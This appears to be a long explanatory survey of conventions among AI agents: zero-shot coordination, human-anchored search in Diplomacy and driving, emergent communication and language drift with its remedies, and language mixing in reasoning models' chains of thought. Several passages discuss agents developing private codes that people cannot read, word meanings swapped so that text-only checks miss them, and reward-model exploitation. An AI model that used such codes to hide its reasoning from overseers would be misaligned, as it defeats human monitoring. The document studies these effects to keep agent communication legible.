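For example, suppose two players who cannot communicate each choose one of ten levers. They score 1 if they choose the same lever, or 0.9 if that lever is the tenth, and nothing if they choose different levers. Two copies of an AI player trained together might settle on lever 3 and score 1 every time, while another pair might do equally well with lever 7. But a player from the first pair will always score zero with a player from the second. If each pair settles at random on one of the nine best levers, players from different pairs average only 0.11.

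*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2020) used a lever game to test a remedy. Other-play training randomly relabels the game's interchangeable parts for one partner and maximises the average score over all relabellings. An agent that picks lever 3 matches its relabelled partner only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The tenth lever is unique, so relabelling doesn't affect it, and choosing it always scores 0.9. Agents trained separately can therefore both learn to choose it.

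The standard test is Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see everyone's cards except their own and can give a limited number of hints about colour or rank. Agents trained by self-play reach superhuman scores when they play with copies of themselves, partly through private conventions. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (2023) gives the example of hinting "blue" to make a partner play the first card from the left. The hint is true, but an outsider can't tell from it which card to play. Agents trained to communicate develop similar codes.

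Other-play shuffles the colours in Hanabi, so a convention that depends on blue stops working. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) reports that this improved play with people and with independently trained agents. But other-play requires someone to know which parts of a game are interchangeable, and finding them is computationally hard. Shuffling colours also wouldn't stop agents from adopting a rule that a hint of any colour means "play the leftmost card". Cui and colleagues avoid having to know the interchangeable parts by training a series of agents, each learning to play with the one a level below. They report competitive results, including with a bot that imitates people.

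Tests for language-model agents now include the same problem. The original Tiny Hanabi, a toy game, has a single best policy, so *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) changed the game's payoffs to create two equally good conventions and a safe fallback.

The problem also appears when agents play with people in a simple version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and Ho (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, found that self-play agents did very well with each other. When paired with a model of human play, they did significantly worse than agents designed to play with that model. The same was true with real people, though the difference was smaller. The agents designed to play with the human model did better because they adapted to what the person did.

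Training with varied partners helps only if they vary in the ways that people do. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), the training partners had different conventions but all made onion soup, the most rewarding recipe. When a person gathered only tomatoes, the agent trained with them still added onions, which spoiled the soup.

Choosing partners more deliberately can work without human data. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) trained an agent called CoMeDi to handle a range of conventions. In one kitchen, people averaged 3.25 when paired with an expert human, and CoMeDi was the only agent to exceed that average, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.045).

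### piKL: a search that stays near human play

Human data offers a more direct way to choose a convention. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021), the researchers trained a network to imitate people and then searched for better moves, with a cost for moving away from the imitation. Their method, piKL, gives each player the objective

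U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π‖τ)

where π is the player's policy, u(π) is its expected value against the other players' policies, τ is the human-imitating policy, called the anchor, and λ is the cost per nat of divergence. The formula has the same form as the KL-penalised objective for language models. Here, though, it operates while the program is choosing a move, and the other players' policies are changing too.

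Jacob and colleagues tested piKL on Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres and all move at once. They used the version without conversation, so players have to cooperate by anticipating one another. On each turn, the program takes up to 30 likely actions for each player from the imitation network. It repeatedly samples an action for everyone, uses a second network to estimate the results, and keeps a running total of what each alternative would have earned. After many rounds of sampling, each player's policy approaches the same kind of optimum as in KL-penalised training, with the anchor as the reference model, λ as β and an action's average value as its reward. The program plays from its average policy over all the rounds.

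Suppose people choose action A 80% of the time and B 20%, and B is worth 0.05 more. With λ = 0.1, the probability of B rises only to 29%. With λ = 0.001, the program almost always plays B. If B were worth only 0.001 more, the program would play B about 40% of the time at the same low λ. A weak anchor (low λ) therefore gives up little value and matters mainly when two actions are almost equally good, as when choosing between equally good conventions.

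In Diplomacy, piKL with λ = 0.1 predicted human moves about as well as imitation alone and scored 1.4 times as much. With λ = 0.001, it beat search without an anchor by about 5% on score and 6% on accuracy in predicting human moves.

Programs that learned without an anchor to human play did badly with other agents. DORA, which learned from scratch, was superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) reports that in the full game it plays poorly with agents other than itself. Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted only 29.1% of human moves. A related program that started from a human-trained policy before self-play predicted 37.8%. Starting from human data is therefore not enough to make a program predict human moves well if later training can move it away from that data.

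Jacob and colleagues also ran a tournament in which they drew all seven players at random from a pool of eight programs, several of which imitated people. An average player would score 14.3%.

| Program | Average score |
|---|---|
| piKL, λ = 0.001 | 32.9% |
| RMBot, similar search without an anchor | 31.3% |
| BRBot | 16.1% |
| SearchBot | 13.4% |
| Imitation alone | 7.9% |
| Three earlier programs | 3.7–4.9% |

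Search accounts for most of the advantage over imitation. The anchor added only 1.6 points, and each of the top two scores has a standard error of 0.7, so the gain from anchoring is uncertain.

Later work used the anchor in training as well as in search. In Hanabi, *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) kept the same human-imitating anchor throughout, to stop the policy from drifting from human conventions. ProRL does the opposite with language models by resetting its reference model.

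In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues used ordinary tree search, which already acts like search with a KL penalty. The table shows how often the program's first choice matched the human move.

| | Imitation alone | With search, moderate anchor | With search, weak anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, players rated about 1900 | 53.2% | 54.3% | 52.4% |
| Go professionals | 57.8% | 58.5% | 57.1% |

Some search settings won more than 90% of games against a network that only imitates people, and also predicted people's moves better than that network did. This is probably because strong players look ahead, which imitation alone does not capture well. Search improved prediction accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points for chess players rated about 1100, compared with 1.1 for those rated about 1900.

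### Thirty minutes of human driving

Driving also depends on conventions. A car trained only to reach its destination safely might learn to drive there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Developers can add more rules to the reward, but *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) notes that an earlier system needed nine separately tuned reward terms.

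Their own reward has only two terms: +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They first trained a small policy to imitate recorded human driving, then kept it fixed as the anchor for 20 billion steps of self-play. The KL penalty is measured from the anchor to the new policy, so it is largest when the car stops doing things that people often do.

To test the cars, Cornelisse and colleagues placed them in traffic replayed from recordings of real road users.

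| Training | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no human data | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Self-play with 10 minutes of human driving | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Self-play with 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Self-play with 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| Imitation-based system, 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of data, at-fault collisions fell by two-thirds. In a related comparison, the share of these collisions with an impact above 15 miles per hour fell from 23.3% to 2.0%. The anchored cars also kept greater distances and gave way at junctions.

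On a standard measure of realism, the 30-minute version scored 0.725 and pure self-play scored 0.680. The imitation-based system was the most human-like, at 0.755, but it was not the safest.

The recorded road users could not react to the car, so these results don't show how well it would cooperate with live drivers. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored cars' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

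### When an anchor costs strength

In a two-player zero-sum game, an anchor can't improve on optimal play. Jacob and colleagues prove that piKL's possible loss in such a game is at most proportional to λ, so a weak anchor does little harm. In Go, AlphaGo Master used AlphaGo Zero's algorithm and network design, but also human data and hand-designed features. It had beaten top professionals 60–0, yet it lost to the larger AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. The match doesn't isolate the effect of human data, but it shows that the stronger result didn't require human examples.

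Anchoring a program to human play can still help in such games if the program would otherwise play poorly. When it has little time to search, for example, the moves people tend to play are a good guide to which moves to consider. With enough self-play, the program can learn to pick these moves better than it could from human play.

When other players follow human conventions, an anchor can make a program stronger by matching its expectations to theirs. The benefit depends on the anchor's quality. With an anchor built from only 10 minutes of driving data, at-fault collisions fell, but total collisions rose from 2.7% to 3.9% and overall success declined. Even a good anchor can be a drawback if speed is part of the goal. Anchored cars took 64 time steps on average to finish a trip that pure self-play finished in 38. In traffic, much of the extra time came from driving at a more human pace.

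## Agents that talk to each other: invented codes, language drift and remedies

Two agents learning to communicate must coordinate on the meaning of every word, just as players in the lever game must coordinate on a lever. Any symbol can mean anything as long as both agents use it the same way, and a reward for success does not favour the meanings people use. Agents that start with no language invent a code, while agents that start with English may garble it or change the words' meanings.

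### The Lewis signalling game

Most of this research uses versions of a game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (Brandizzi, 2023) describes the best-known version, in which a speaker sees a target, such as a picture of a pencil, and sends a message. A listener sees several pictures and has to pick the target using only the message. In another version, the listener has to reconstruct the target.

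There are two perfect codes for two objects and two signals, and 3,628,800 for ten of each. Every perfect code earns the full reward, so chance largely decides which one a pair of agents learns.

In *Anti-efficient encoding in emergent communication* (2019), Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained a speaker network and a listener network together. The speaker received one of 1,000 inputs and wrote a string of symbols. The listener read the string and gave a probability to each of the 1,000 inputs. Both networks started with random weights, so their first messages and answers were random.

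The loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the listener gives to the true input. The training program can adjust the listener's weights directly to reduce L. It can't do this for the speaker, because the speaker sends whole symbols and a tiny change in its weights usually leaves the message as it was. Instead, the program changes the speaker's weights in proportion to

(b − L) × ∇ log P(m)

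where b is a running average of recent losses, P(m) is the speaker's probability for the message m that it sent, and ∇ marks the direction in which the weights must move to raise log P(m). Messages that do better than average become more likely.

At the start, a listener that spreads its guesses evenly over 1,000 inputs has a loss of about 6.9. If a random string happens to lead it to give the true input a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6. That is 2.3 below the average, so the speaker becomes more likely to send that string for that input. The listener also learns to connect the string with the input, so an early accident can become a convention.

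### Why invented codes are hard to read

People can understand "red square" even if they have never seen one, because "red" and "square" mean the same things in other phrases. A language with this property is compositional. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested when invented codes are compositional.

Their game used 64 objects, one for every combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent saw an object, and the other had to find out two of its attributes, such as shape and colour, by asking two one-symbol questions. The agents trained on 80% of the objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

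| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Does the answering agent remember the first question? | Both attributes right, new objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Yes | 25.6% |
| 3 | 12 | Yes | 38.5% |
| 3 | 4 | No | 74.4% |

In Kottur and colleagues' experiments, all three pairs of agents scored 100% on the objects they had practised with. When each agent had 64 symbols, the answering agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, so the code failed on objects that had no assigned pair. With 12 answer symbols, the agents had enough to give each colour, shape and style its own symbol, but they reused symbols for different attributes, and the meaning of the second answer depended on the first.

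Counting the possible codes helps explain this. Suppose a speaker describes each of the 64 objects with three symbols, each drawn from a set of four. There are 64 possible messages, so there are 64! ways (about 10⁸⁹) to give each object its own message. Only 82,944 of these codes are compositional, with one position always giving the colour, another the shape and the third the style. All 64! codes earn the same reward, so the game provides no incentive to choose a compositional one, though a network's structure may make some codes easier to learn than others.

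Taking away the answering agent's memory and most of its symbols forced the agents to be consistent. In the resulting code, the questioning agent used Y to ask for the shape and X to ask for the colour. The answer 2 meant "square" after Y, and 4 meant "red" after X.

None of these symbols comes from a human language, but a person with a glossary of three questions and twelve answers could follow every conversation, including those about objects the agents had never discussed before. So a code can be unlike human language and still be easy to decipher if its parts have stable meanings. But Kottur and colleagues obtained such a code only by choosing restrictions that suited a very small world, and even then the agents made mistakes on new objects.

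### Long messages for common things

In human languages, common words tend to be short. Chaabouni and colleagues tested whether invented codes share this pattern by making some of their 1,000 inputs much more frequent than others. The most common input came up 13% of the time.

The agents instead gave the most common inputs the longest messages. With 40 symbols available and a limit of 30 per message, their messages averaged 29.40 symbols, weighted by how often each input occurred. The most efficient code would average 2.29, and random typing would average 21.30. For comparison, the 1,000 most common English words average 3.68 letters. The agents filled much of the space by repeating one symbol.

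Chaabouni and colleagues traced this to the listener. Untrained speakers did not favor long messages, but untrained listeners distinguished the long, repetitive ones more easily than messages with the lengths and letters of English words. People shorten common words to save effort, but training did not penalize the speaker network for extra symbols.

Adding a penalty for each symbol reduced the average message length to 7.22 and led the agents to use shorter messages for common inputs. Training was slower and failed more often, and with a high enough penalty the agents never learned to communicate. Shorter messages alone wouldn't make the code readable, since an outsider still wouldn't know what the symbols meant.

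### Facebook's negotiation agents

In 2017, Mike Lewis and colleagues at Facebook trained agents to bargain in English over books, hats and balls. The agents first imitated human negotiations and then practised with each other to win more points. When both agents kept learning during practice, their messages moved away from human language, so the researchers stopped updating one agent and trained the other against it.

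The Facebook researchers wanted agents that could negotiate with people, and garbled English was no use for that, so they changed the training set-up and published the results. News stories later claimed, wrongly, that Facebook had shut the agents down in alarm because they had invented a secret language. The episode is an early example of language drift in agents that had already learned English.

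### Translation as a test of drift

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation, because nobody knows exactly what each message should have been. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* solves this with a translation game. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and a second agent, which sees only the English, translates it into German. Both agents first learn from human translations, then train together. In this second stage, the first agent's reward is the log-probability that the second gives to the correct German sentence, with no term for the quality of the English.

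The researchers scored both translations with BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The German score measures success at the task, and a fall in the English score measures drift.

| Training | English score | German score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training together | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Only the second agent learns | 27.18 | 22.37 |
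| Both learn, reward for German only | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Both learn, with a picture check | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Both learn, with a fluency check | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Both learn, with both checks | 23.65 | 27.87 |

Most of the improvement in German came from the second agent adapting to the first. Letting the first agent change as well added only 2.1 points and cut the English score by more than half.

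In one case, the first agent described an old man in a black jacket as "a old teaching black" and ended by repeating "table". The second agent still produced the German for "an older man". In another run, the first agent began to write "punk" for "child", using it in 15 of the 35 test sentences where the human translation had "child". No training text linked the two words, so the agents must have developed this meaning between them.

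The first agent also wrote far too much, because the reward did not penalize length. The researchers had to limit each English message to the length of the French sentence, since extra length alone would have lowered the English score.

### Structural, semantic and pragmatic drift

Lazaridou and colleagues divide language drift into three types, using the game in which a speaker describes one of two pictures.

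Structural drift is a loss of grammar or fluency, as when "is it a cat?" becomes "is cat?". Researchers measure it by the message's log-probability under a language model given only the text.

Semantic drift is a change in what words literally mean. For example, one of the speakers used "tree" for the ground. Lazaridou and colleagues measured this drift by computing the log-probability of the message under a model that also sees the target picture, and by counting how many words and three-word sequences the message shared with human captions of the picture.

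Pragmatic drift occurs when a person draws a different conclusion from a message than the trained listener does. Scoring the text can't measure this directly, so the researchers subtracted people's success rate from the trained listener's. The table gives both rates for pairs of similar pictures, where guessing would succeed half the time.

| Speaker | Trained listener | People |
|---|---|---|
| Learned only from the game | 98% | 50% |
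| Learned only to caption pictures | 77% | 78% |
| Captioner, then trained on the game without a KL penalty | 82% | 62% |
| Captioner, then trained on the game with a KL penalty | 79% | 69% |

The speaker that learned only from the game had the best results with its partner, but people learned nothing from its messages. Training the captioner on the game without a KL penalty reduced its messages to repeated words and lowered the score for how well they fit the picture from −7.72 to −279.55. With the penalty, the score was −10.78, but people still understood the messages less well than the original captioner's.

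Pragmatic drift can happen even when every message is fluent and true, as it did with the speaker that could only choose among human captions. When only the part that chose between captions could learn, people succeeded more often (92%) than the trained listener (88%). When the speaker's image network could learn too, people succeeded 90% of the time and the listener 92%. The wider gap reported earlier, 88% for people and 96% for the listener, came from the version in which both agents' image networks could learn.

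In one test, the speaker chose the caption "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. A person could only guess which picture it meant, but the trained listener picked correctly. The two agents had attached some extra meaning to the caption, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the picture.

### When "red" means "blue"

A simple example shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose every picture contains one block, equally likely to be red or blue. The speaker writes "The block is red" for blue blocks and "The block is blue" for red ones, and the listener has learned the same swap. A person who reads the message then has to choose between a picture of a red block and one of a blue block.

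| Measure | Normal meanings | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained listener's success | 100% | 100% |
| Log-probability under a text-only language model | No change | No change |
| Words shared with a correct caption | 4 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Probability of the colour word, given the picture | 99% | 1% |
| Human listener's success | 100% | 0% |

The task score does not detect the swap, and neither does the text-only language model, assuming it finds the two sentences equally likely. A count of word frequencies would not detect it either, because the speaker uses both colour words as often as before. Word overlap falls only slightly, even though the wrong word is the one that matters.

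A model that sees the picture detects the swap immediately. Likewise, the swap changes the KL divergence only if the reference model sees the picture, in which case the divergence rises from about 0.01 to 4.6 nats per message. If the reference model sees only the text, the divergence is 0.69 nats whether or not the speaker swaps the meanings.

Now suppose that every picture contains both a red block and a blue one, and the speaker has to say which to pick up. "Pick up the red block" fits the picture even if the speaker uses "red" to mean blue, so checking the words against the picture will miss the swap. To detect it, someone has to give the message to a listener that did not train with the speaker and see which block it picks up. Some reasoning models also seem to use familiar words in new senses, and there is usually no picture to check their words against.

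### Mixing human examples into self-play

The most direct remedy is to keep training on human language while the agents play. Supervised self-play, or S2P, alternates between the two or adds their losses together:

loss = game loss + α × loss on human text

A larger α gives the human examples more weight. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* tested three values in the translation game. With α at 0.1, the German score rose by 11.8 points but the English drifted. Values of 1 and 5 stopped the drift, but the German score ended nearly three points lower at 5 than at 1.

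The protection may not last. In *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning*, Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) trained for longer and saw the English score collapse after about 150,000 steps. A larger α only delayed this. The two losses pulled the speaker's weights in unrelated directions early in training, but in opposite directions from about the time of the collapse. This conflict may have arisen because the human text came from talks while the game used picture captions. Lu and colleagues did not establish how the conflict led to drift.

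In the picture game, more weight on human captions made the messages more fluent but no easier to understand. When Lazaridou and colleagues raised the weight from 0.1 to 1, the text-only score improved from −18.08 to −10.68, while people's success rate fell from 71% to 69%. Both rates are below the 78% people reached with the captioner that never played the game.

### Checking fluency and pictures

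*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* adds two checks to the first agent's reward:

R = log p(German | English) + β₁ × log p(English) + β₂ × log p(picture | English)

The first term is the original reward. The second comes from a language model and rewards fluent English. The third, called visual grounding, measures how well the English message identifies the photograph that belongs to the sentence, as estimated by a model trained to match captions with photographs.

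A sentence on the wrong subject could pass the fluency check alone. The picture check alone did little for the English score, because a jumble of the right nouns can still identify a photograph. With both checks, the English score recovered from 12.38 to 23.65, and the German score was higher than with either check alone. The researchers found no cases like "punk" in this version. The agents translated better when they had to stay closer to English, so they did not need to drift to do well at the task.

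The language model's training text mattered at least as much as the pictures. The scores in the table come from using a language model trained on Wikipedia. Replacing it with one trained on picture captions raised the English score from 21.63 to 25.05 without any picture check, and adding the check raised it to 26.24.

This method needs a photograph for every training sentence. That is easy for a caption describing children on rocks, but it is hard to see what photograph would check a sentence about a legal exception or a step in a proof.

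### Choosing from a fixed model's messages

Lazaridou and colleagues trained a captioner on human captions and then froze it. For each target picture, the captioner wrote 20 candidate messages, and a separate network learned from the game which one to send. The reward could change which message the network chose but not how the captioner wrote.

This gave the best results with people. The simplest version reached 81%. The best version, which also estimates how a listener would interpret each candidate, reached 86% with people but only 83% with its trained listener.

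Freezing the captioner does not rule out semantic drift, since the speaker that wrote "tree" for the ground used the simplest version of this method. If the captioner sometimes makes a mistake, the chooser can learn to select the mistaken caption. The method also depends on at least one of the 20 candidates being useful. Lazaridou and colleagues expect it to work poorly with a general language model, whose samples may have little to do with the situation.

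Pragmatic drift needs a different remedy, because it comes from the speaker and listener adapting to each other. The researchers trained a listener on informative human captions, froze it, and used it to reward new speakers. People's success rate rose from 81% to 86% for the simplest chooser and from 69% to 75% for the captioner with a KL penalty, but fell from 71% to 68% for the speaker that mixed captioning with the game. Freezing the listener stops it from adapting to a new convention, though a speaker can still learn to exploit its mistakes.

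### Seeded iterated learning

Seeded iterated learning is based on an idea from research on how languages evolve. Each generation learns a language from a limited number of examples, so regular patterns survive and exceptions tend to disappear.

The method starts with a speaker that has learned from human text, called the student. Each round has four steps:

1. Copy the student to make a teacher.
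2. Train the teacher on the game with a listener.
3. Have the teacher write messages, and train the student to imitate them for a limited number of steps.
4. Let the student's listener adapt to its new messages.

*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* reports that, in the translation game, its method raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its starting level. Ordinary training on the game raised the German score by 11.3 points but lowered the English score by 10.2.

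The imitation step seems to filter out drift. In most rounds, a language model assigned higher probability to the student's English than to the teacher's, even though the student had learned from the teacher. If the teacher plays for too long, it has already drifted by the time the student copies it. In a small signalling game, the protection against drift also weakened when the student spent too long copying the teacher's full probabilities, because it then learned the teacher's irregularities too.

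The researchers stopped the cycle after 20,000, 40,000 or 60,000 steps and continued with ordinary training. Each time, the English began to deteriorate sharply while the German kept improving. The method limits drift only while it is running, because the game's reward still does not favor English.

Seeded iterated learning never goes back to human text after the start. Lu and colleagues found that this left the trained speaker writing fluent English but giving low probabilities to human translations. Their supervised variant adds the human-text loss from S2P to the teacher's training, while the student imitates as before. It had the highest English score of the methods they compared, matched the others in German and avoided the late collapse. It also gave human translations a higher probability than the original method did, though not as high as S2P did.

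The main tests of both methods used translation scores, language models and, for the original method, a model that matched messages to pictures. These tests did not include human listeners, so they show that the English stayed close to human translations but not how well people would understand it in use.

### Elastic Reset

Elastic Reset, a method from 2023, leaves the reward alone and periodically moves the model back. During training, the program keeps a running average of the model's weights. After each step it updates the average:

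average ← η × average + (1 − η) × current weights

where η is slightly below 1, so the average follows the model slowly. At regular intervals, the program replaces the model with the average, then resets the average to the original model from before reinforcement learning.

If training has moved one weight from 0 to 10 and the average has reached 6, the reset puts the weight back to 6 and the average back to 0. The model loses some of what it has learned but recovers quickly, and the next average starts again from the original model. ProRL's resets instead move the reference model forward to match the current policy.

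Elastic Reset earned more reward with less drift in the same number of training steps when tested on a small translation game, writing positive film reviews, and a technical question-answering chatbot with 7 billion parameters. It requires storing the original weights and the average as well as the model, and the reward dips after each reset. The method changes the weights without checking any messages, so it doesn't distinguish a harmless change of style from a swap of "red" and "blue".

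### Sameness among language-model agents

The agents in these experiments learned from a shared reward for being understood by one partner. Groups of language-model agents often exchange messages without any such training, and their underlying models stay the same. The main concern in recent studies of these groups is that the agents' writing becomes too similar.

The largest test outside a laboratory comes from Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents post. People create the agents, give them instructions and material, and can adjust them later. For *Looking for Something Weird to Happen*, Lai, Woemmel and colleagues (2026) collected 13.5 million posts and comments from January to June 2026 and analysed 30,076 agents that posted regularly. For comparison, they used 10 million posts and comments by people on Reddit.

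The researchers used a model to turn each post into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then measured the distance between posts. Identical posts have a distance of 0, and two unrelated Reddit posts are about 0.89 apart. Their measures included the average distance between an agent's own posts in the same week and the distance from each post to the five most similar posts by other agents.

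| Average distance | Moltbook agents | Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Between an author's own posts in a week | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| To the closest posts by others on the same site | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| To the closest posts by people on Reddit | 0.47 | 0.43 |

Each agent's posts also tended to become less varied. During the agents' first four weeks, the distance between an agent's own posts fell by 0.013 a week, while Reddit users showed no such decline. This narrowing appeared in 65% of the agents that the researchers could follow for at least four weeks, and was statistically significant for 13% when agents were tested individually. Agents also became slightly more like each other, but this trend was weaker and less certain.

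As the agents became more alike, their distance from human writing on Reddit grew slightly, by about 0.001 a week. That change affected agents of all ages at once, so it may reflect changes on Reddit or in the underlying models. The distance measure also responds to topic, genre and length, and it does not test whether people can follow the posts. The study reports no private code.

Lai and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, which Shiiku and colleagues ran with 879 people and many calls to GPT-4o. Networks made up only of AI started out creative but lost diversity over successive rounds, while mixed networks of people and AI kept their diversity.

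On Moltbook, about 13% of the agents ranked in the top fifth both for the variety of their own posts and for their difference from other agents. The researchers interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53 to find out what owners of such agents did. One had discussed books and personal experiences with the agent at length. Another widened an agent's subject from food prices to finance after noticing that it kept replying to the same things. A third advised giving agents material about subjects other than AI, to avoid "agents writing about agents for agents writing about agents".

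In the survey, owners of agents with more varied posts were more likely than other owners to judge their agent by its originality (69% compared with 39%). They did not adjust their agents significantly more often. Among owners who had made a change, however, 39% of this group had most recently altered the model's settings, tools or sources of information, compared with 6% of the others.

These differences don't prove that the owners' efforts caused the novelty. The researchers chose the interviewees by how novel their agents were, and agents with broad tasks or different underlying models might have written more varied posts anyway. The interviewees were also all men, and most had backgrounds in technology.

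Novel agents may also make other agents' posts more diverse. In weeks when a Moltbook community had a larger share of novel agents, the other agents' posts were more diverse, by about 0.3% for each extra percentage point. This association is small and barely statistically significant, and a topic that interested everyone that week could explain both increases.

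## Reasoning text in open-weight models: mixed languages, shorthand and a failed replication

A reasoning model trained only on whether its answers are right doesn't need to write a chain of thought that anyone else can understand, so in principle it could develop a private code, as pairs of communicating agents do. Outside researchers look for this mainly in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because companies with closed models usually release only summaries of the reasoning. They have found mixed languages and terse, note-like writing. They also found gibberish in the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, probably caused by a badly configured server.

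### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

Developers usually teach a model to imitate worked solutions before they start reinforcement learning. For R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model trained only to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) explains that the researchers did this because they suspected human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover.

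The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. A program checked the answer against the known solution or by running code on test cases. Neither part depended on the language or style of the reasoning. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen models exploit them in long training runs.

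At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and GRPO reinforced the better ones. First-attempt accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The reasoning grew longer, and the model began to check its work and try other approaches. Much of the text still sounded human. One intermediate version interrupted a derivation with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

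DeepSeek's researchers found that R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and that the model sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single answer. They attribute the mixing to the base model, which was trained mainly on English and Chinese text.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with a KL penalty, so the lack of one can't explain its language mixing. However, the penalty was weak (β = 0.001), and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 steps, much as ProRL does.

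For its main model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of examples of conversational reasoning. It also added a reward for keeping to one language and a later round of supervised training. R1's writing is therefore weaker evidence than R1-Zero's of what outcome-only training does.

### Where models mix languages

Wang, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models*, gave reasoning models logic puzzles in six languages and exam questions in 15. A program identified the language of each line of reasoning, and the researchers measured the mixture by its entropy:

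H = −Σ p(l) × log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of lines in language l. Reasoning in a single language scores 0. If 50% of the lines are in English, 30% in Chinese and 20% in French, the score is 1.03 with natural logarithms. The measure does not show whether the person who asked the question could read the text, since a model that reasons entirely in English about a Japanese question also scores 0.

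When the question was in English or Chinese, the models mostly kept to that language. When it was in Arabic, French, Hindi or Japanese, they often brought in English or Chinese, though they usually returned to the question's language for the final answer. Harder questions led to more mixing. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output, the entropy was 0.11 for elementary, 0.32 for high-school and 0.39 for college mathematics.

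That Llama model was made by distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger one. Distillation also increased mixing, raising average entropy on the logic puzzles from 0.07 in the original Llama to 0.23 in the distilled version. So a model can pick up mixing by imitation, without being trained on a reward itself.

Wang and colleagues did not test R1-Zero or trace language mixing to a training stage. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared models from successive stages on Chinese versions of 500 mathematics problems.

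| Model | Last stage of training | Problems with a switch | Switches per problem | Text not in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Text prediction | 14.8% | 1.98 | 1.42% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Human examples and feedback | 8.8% | 0.36 | 0.23% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reward for correct answers | 77.4% | 7.22 | 4.28% |
| QwQ-32B | Reward for correct answers | 29.2% | 6.20 | 0.48% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Human examples and feedback | 8.4% | 0.39 | 0.08% |
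| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | Reward for correct answers | 10.9% | 0.21 | 0.82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Several stages, including reward for correct answers | 27.1% | 4.39 | 0.38% |

Rewarding correct answers is associated with more language mixing, while training on human examples and feedback is associated with less, probably because people write and prefer answers in one language. Almost all the switching was from Chinese to English. On the English versions of the problems, QwQ-32B-Preview switched in 0.6% of cases, and R1 and R1-Zero never did.

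R1 switched languages more often than R1-Zero, although DeepSeek had added measures against mixing only to R1. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because they always took the model's most probable next token. Which model mixed languages more also depends on the measure. R1-Zero switched rarely but stayed in the other language for longer, so the share of its text that was not in Chinese was about twice R1's.

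Li and colleagues also followed a small model through reinforcement learning. It mixed languages more as training went on. Among its answers to the same problem, those that mixed languages tended to earn more reward, so GRPO made mixing more common. The researchers call their conclusion about reinforcement learning preliminary because the larger models also differ in other parts of their training.

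The mixed text is often easy for a bilingual reader to follow. In one Chinese sentence, QwQ-32B-Preview used the English word "undefined" for division by zero. It takes one token, while the two usual Chinese terms take two each and are more ambiguous. The model also used English names for theorems and English stock phrases such as "wait a minute". Sometimes it switched languages completely when stuck, but it often still failed to solve the problem.

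### Whether mixing improves accuracy

Both groups tested the effect on accuracy by blocking tokens while the model wrote. Wang and colleagues restricted the reasoning, but not the final answer, to certain scripts, such as Latin letters or Chinese characters. For Hindi puzzles, reasoning in Latin script raised accuracy by 44% to 115% across three distilled models, while reasoning in Hindi's own script gave the worst results. For English, French and Chinese puzzles, reasoning in the language's own script was about as accurate as reasoning with no restriction, and forcing the other script lowered accuracy.

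Allowing both Latin and Chinese scripts was no better than allowing only one. The benefit for Hindi therefore seems to come from reasoning in a language the model knows well, and mixing languages is one way for the model to do that.

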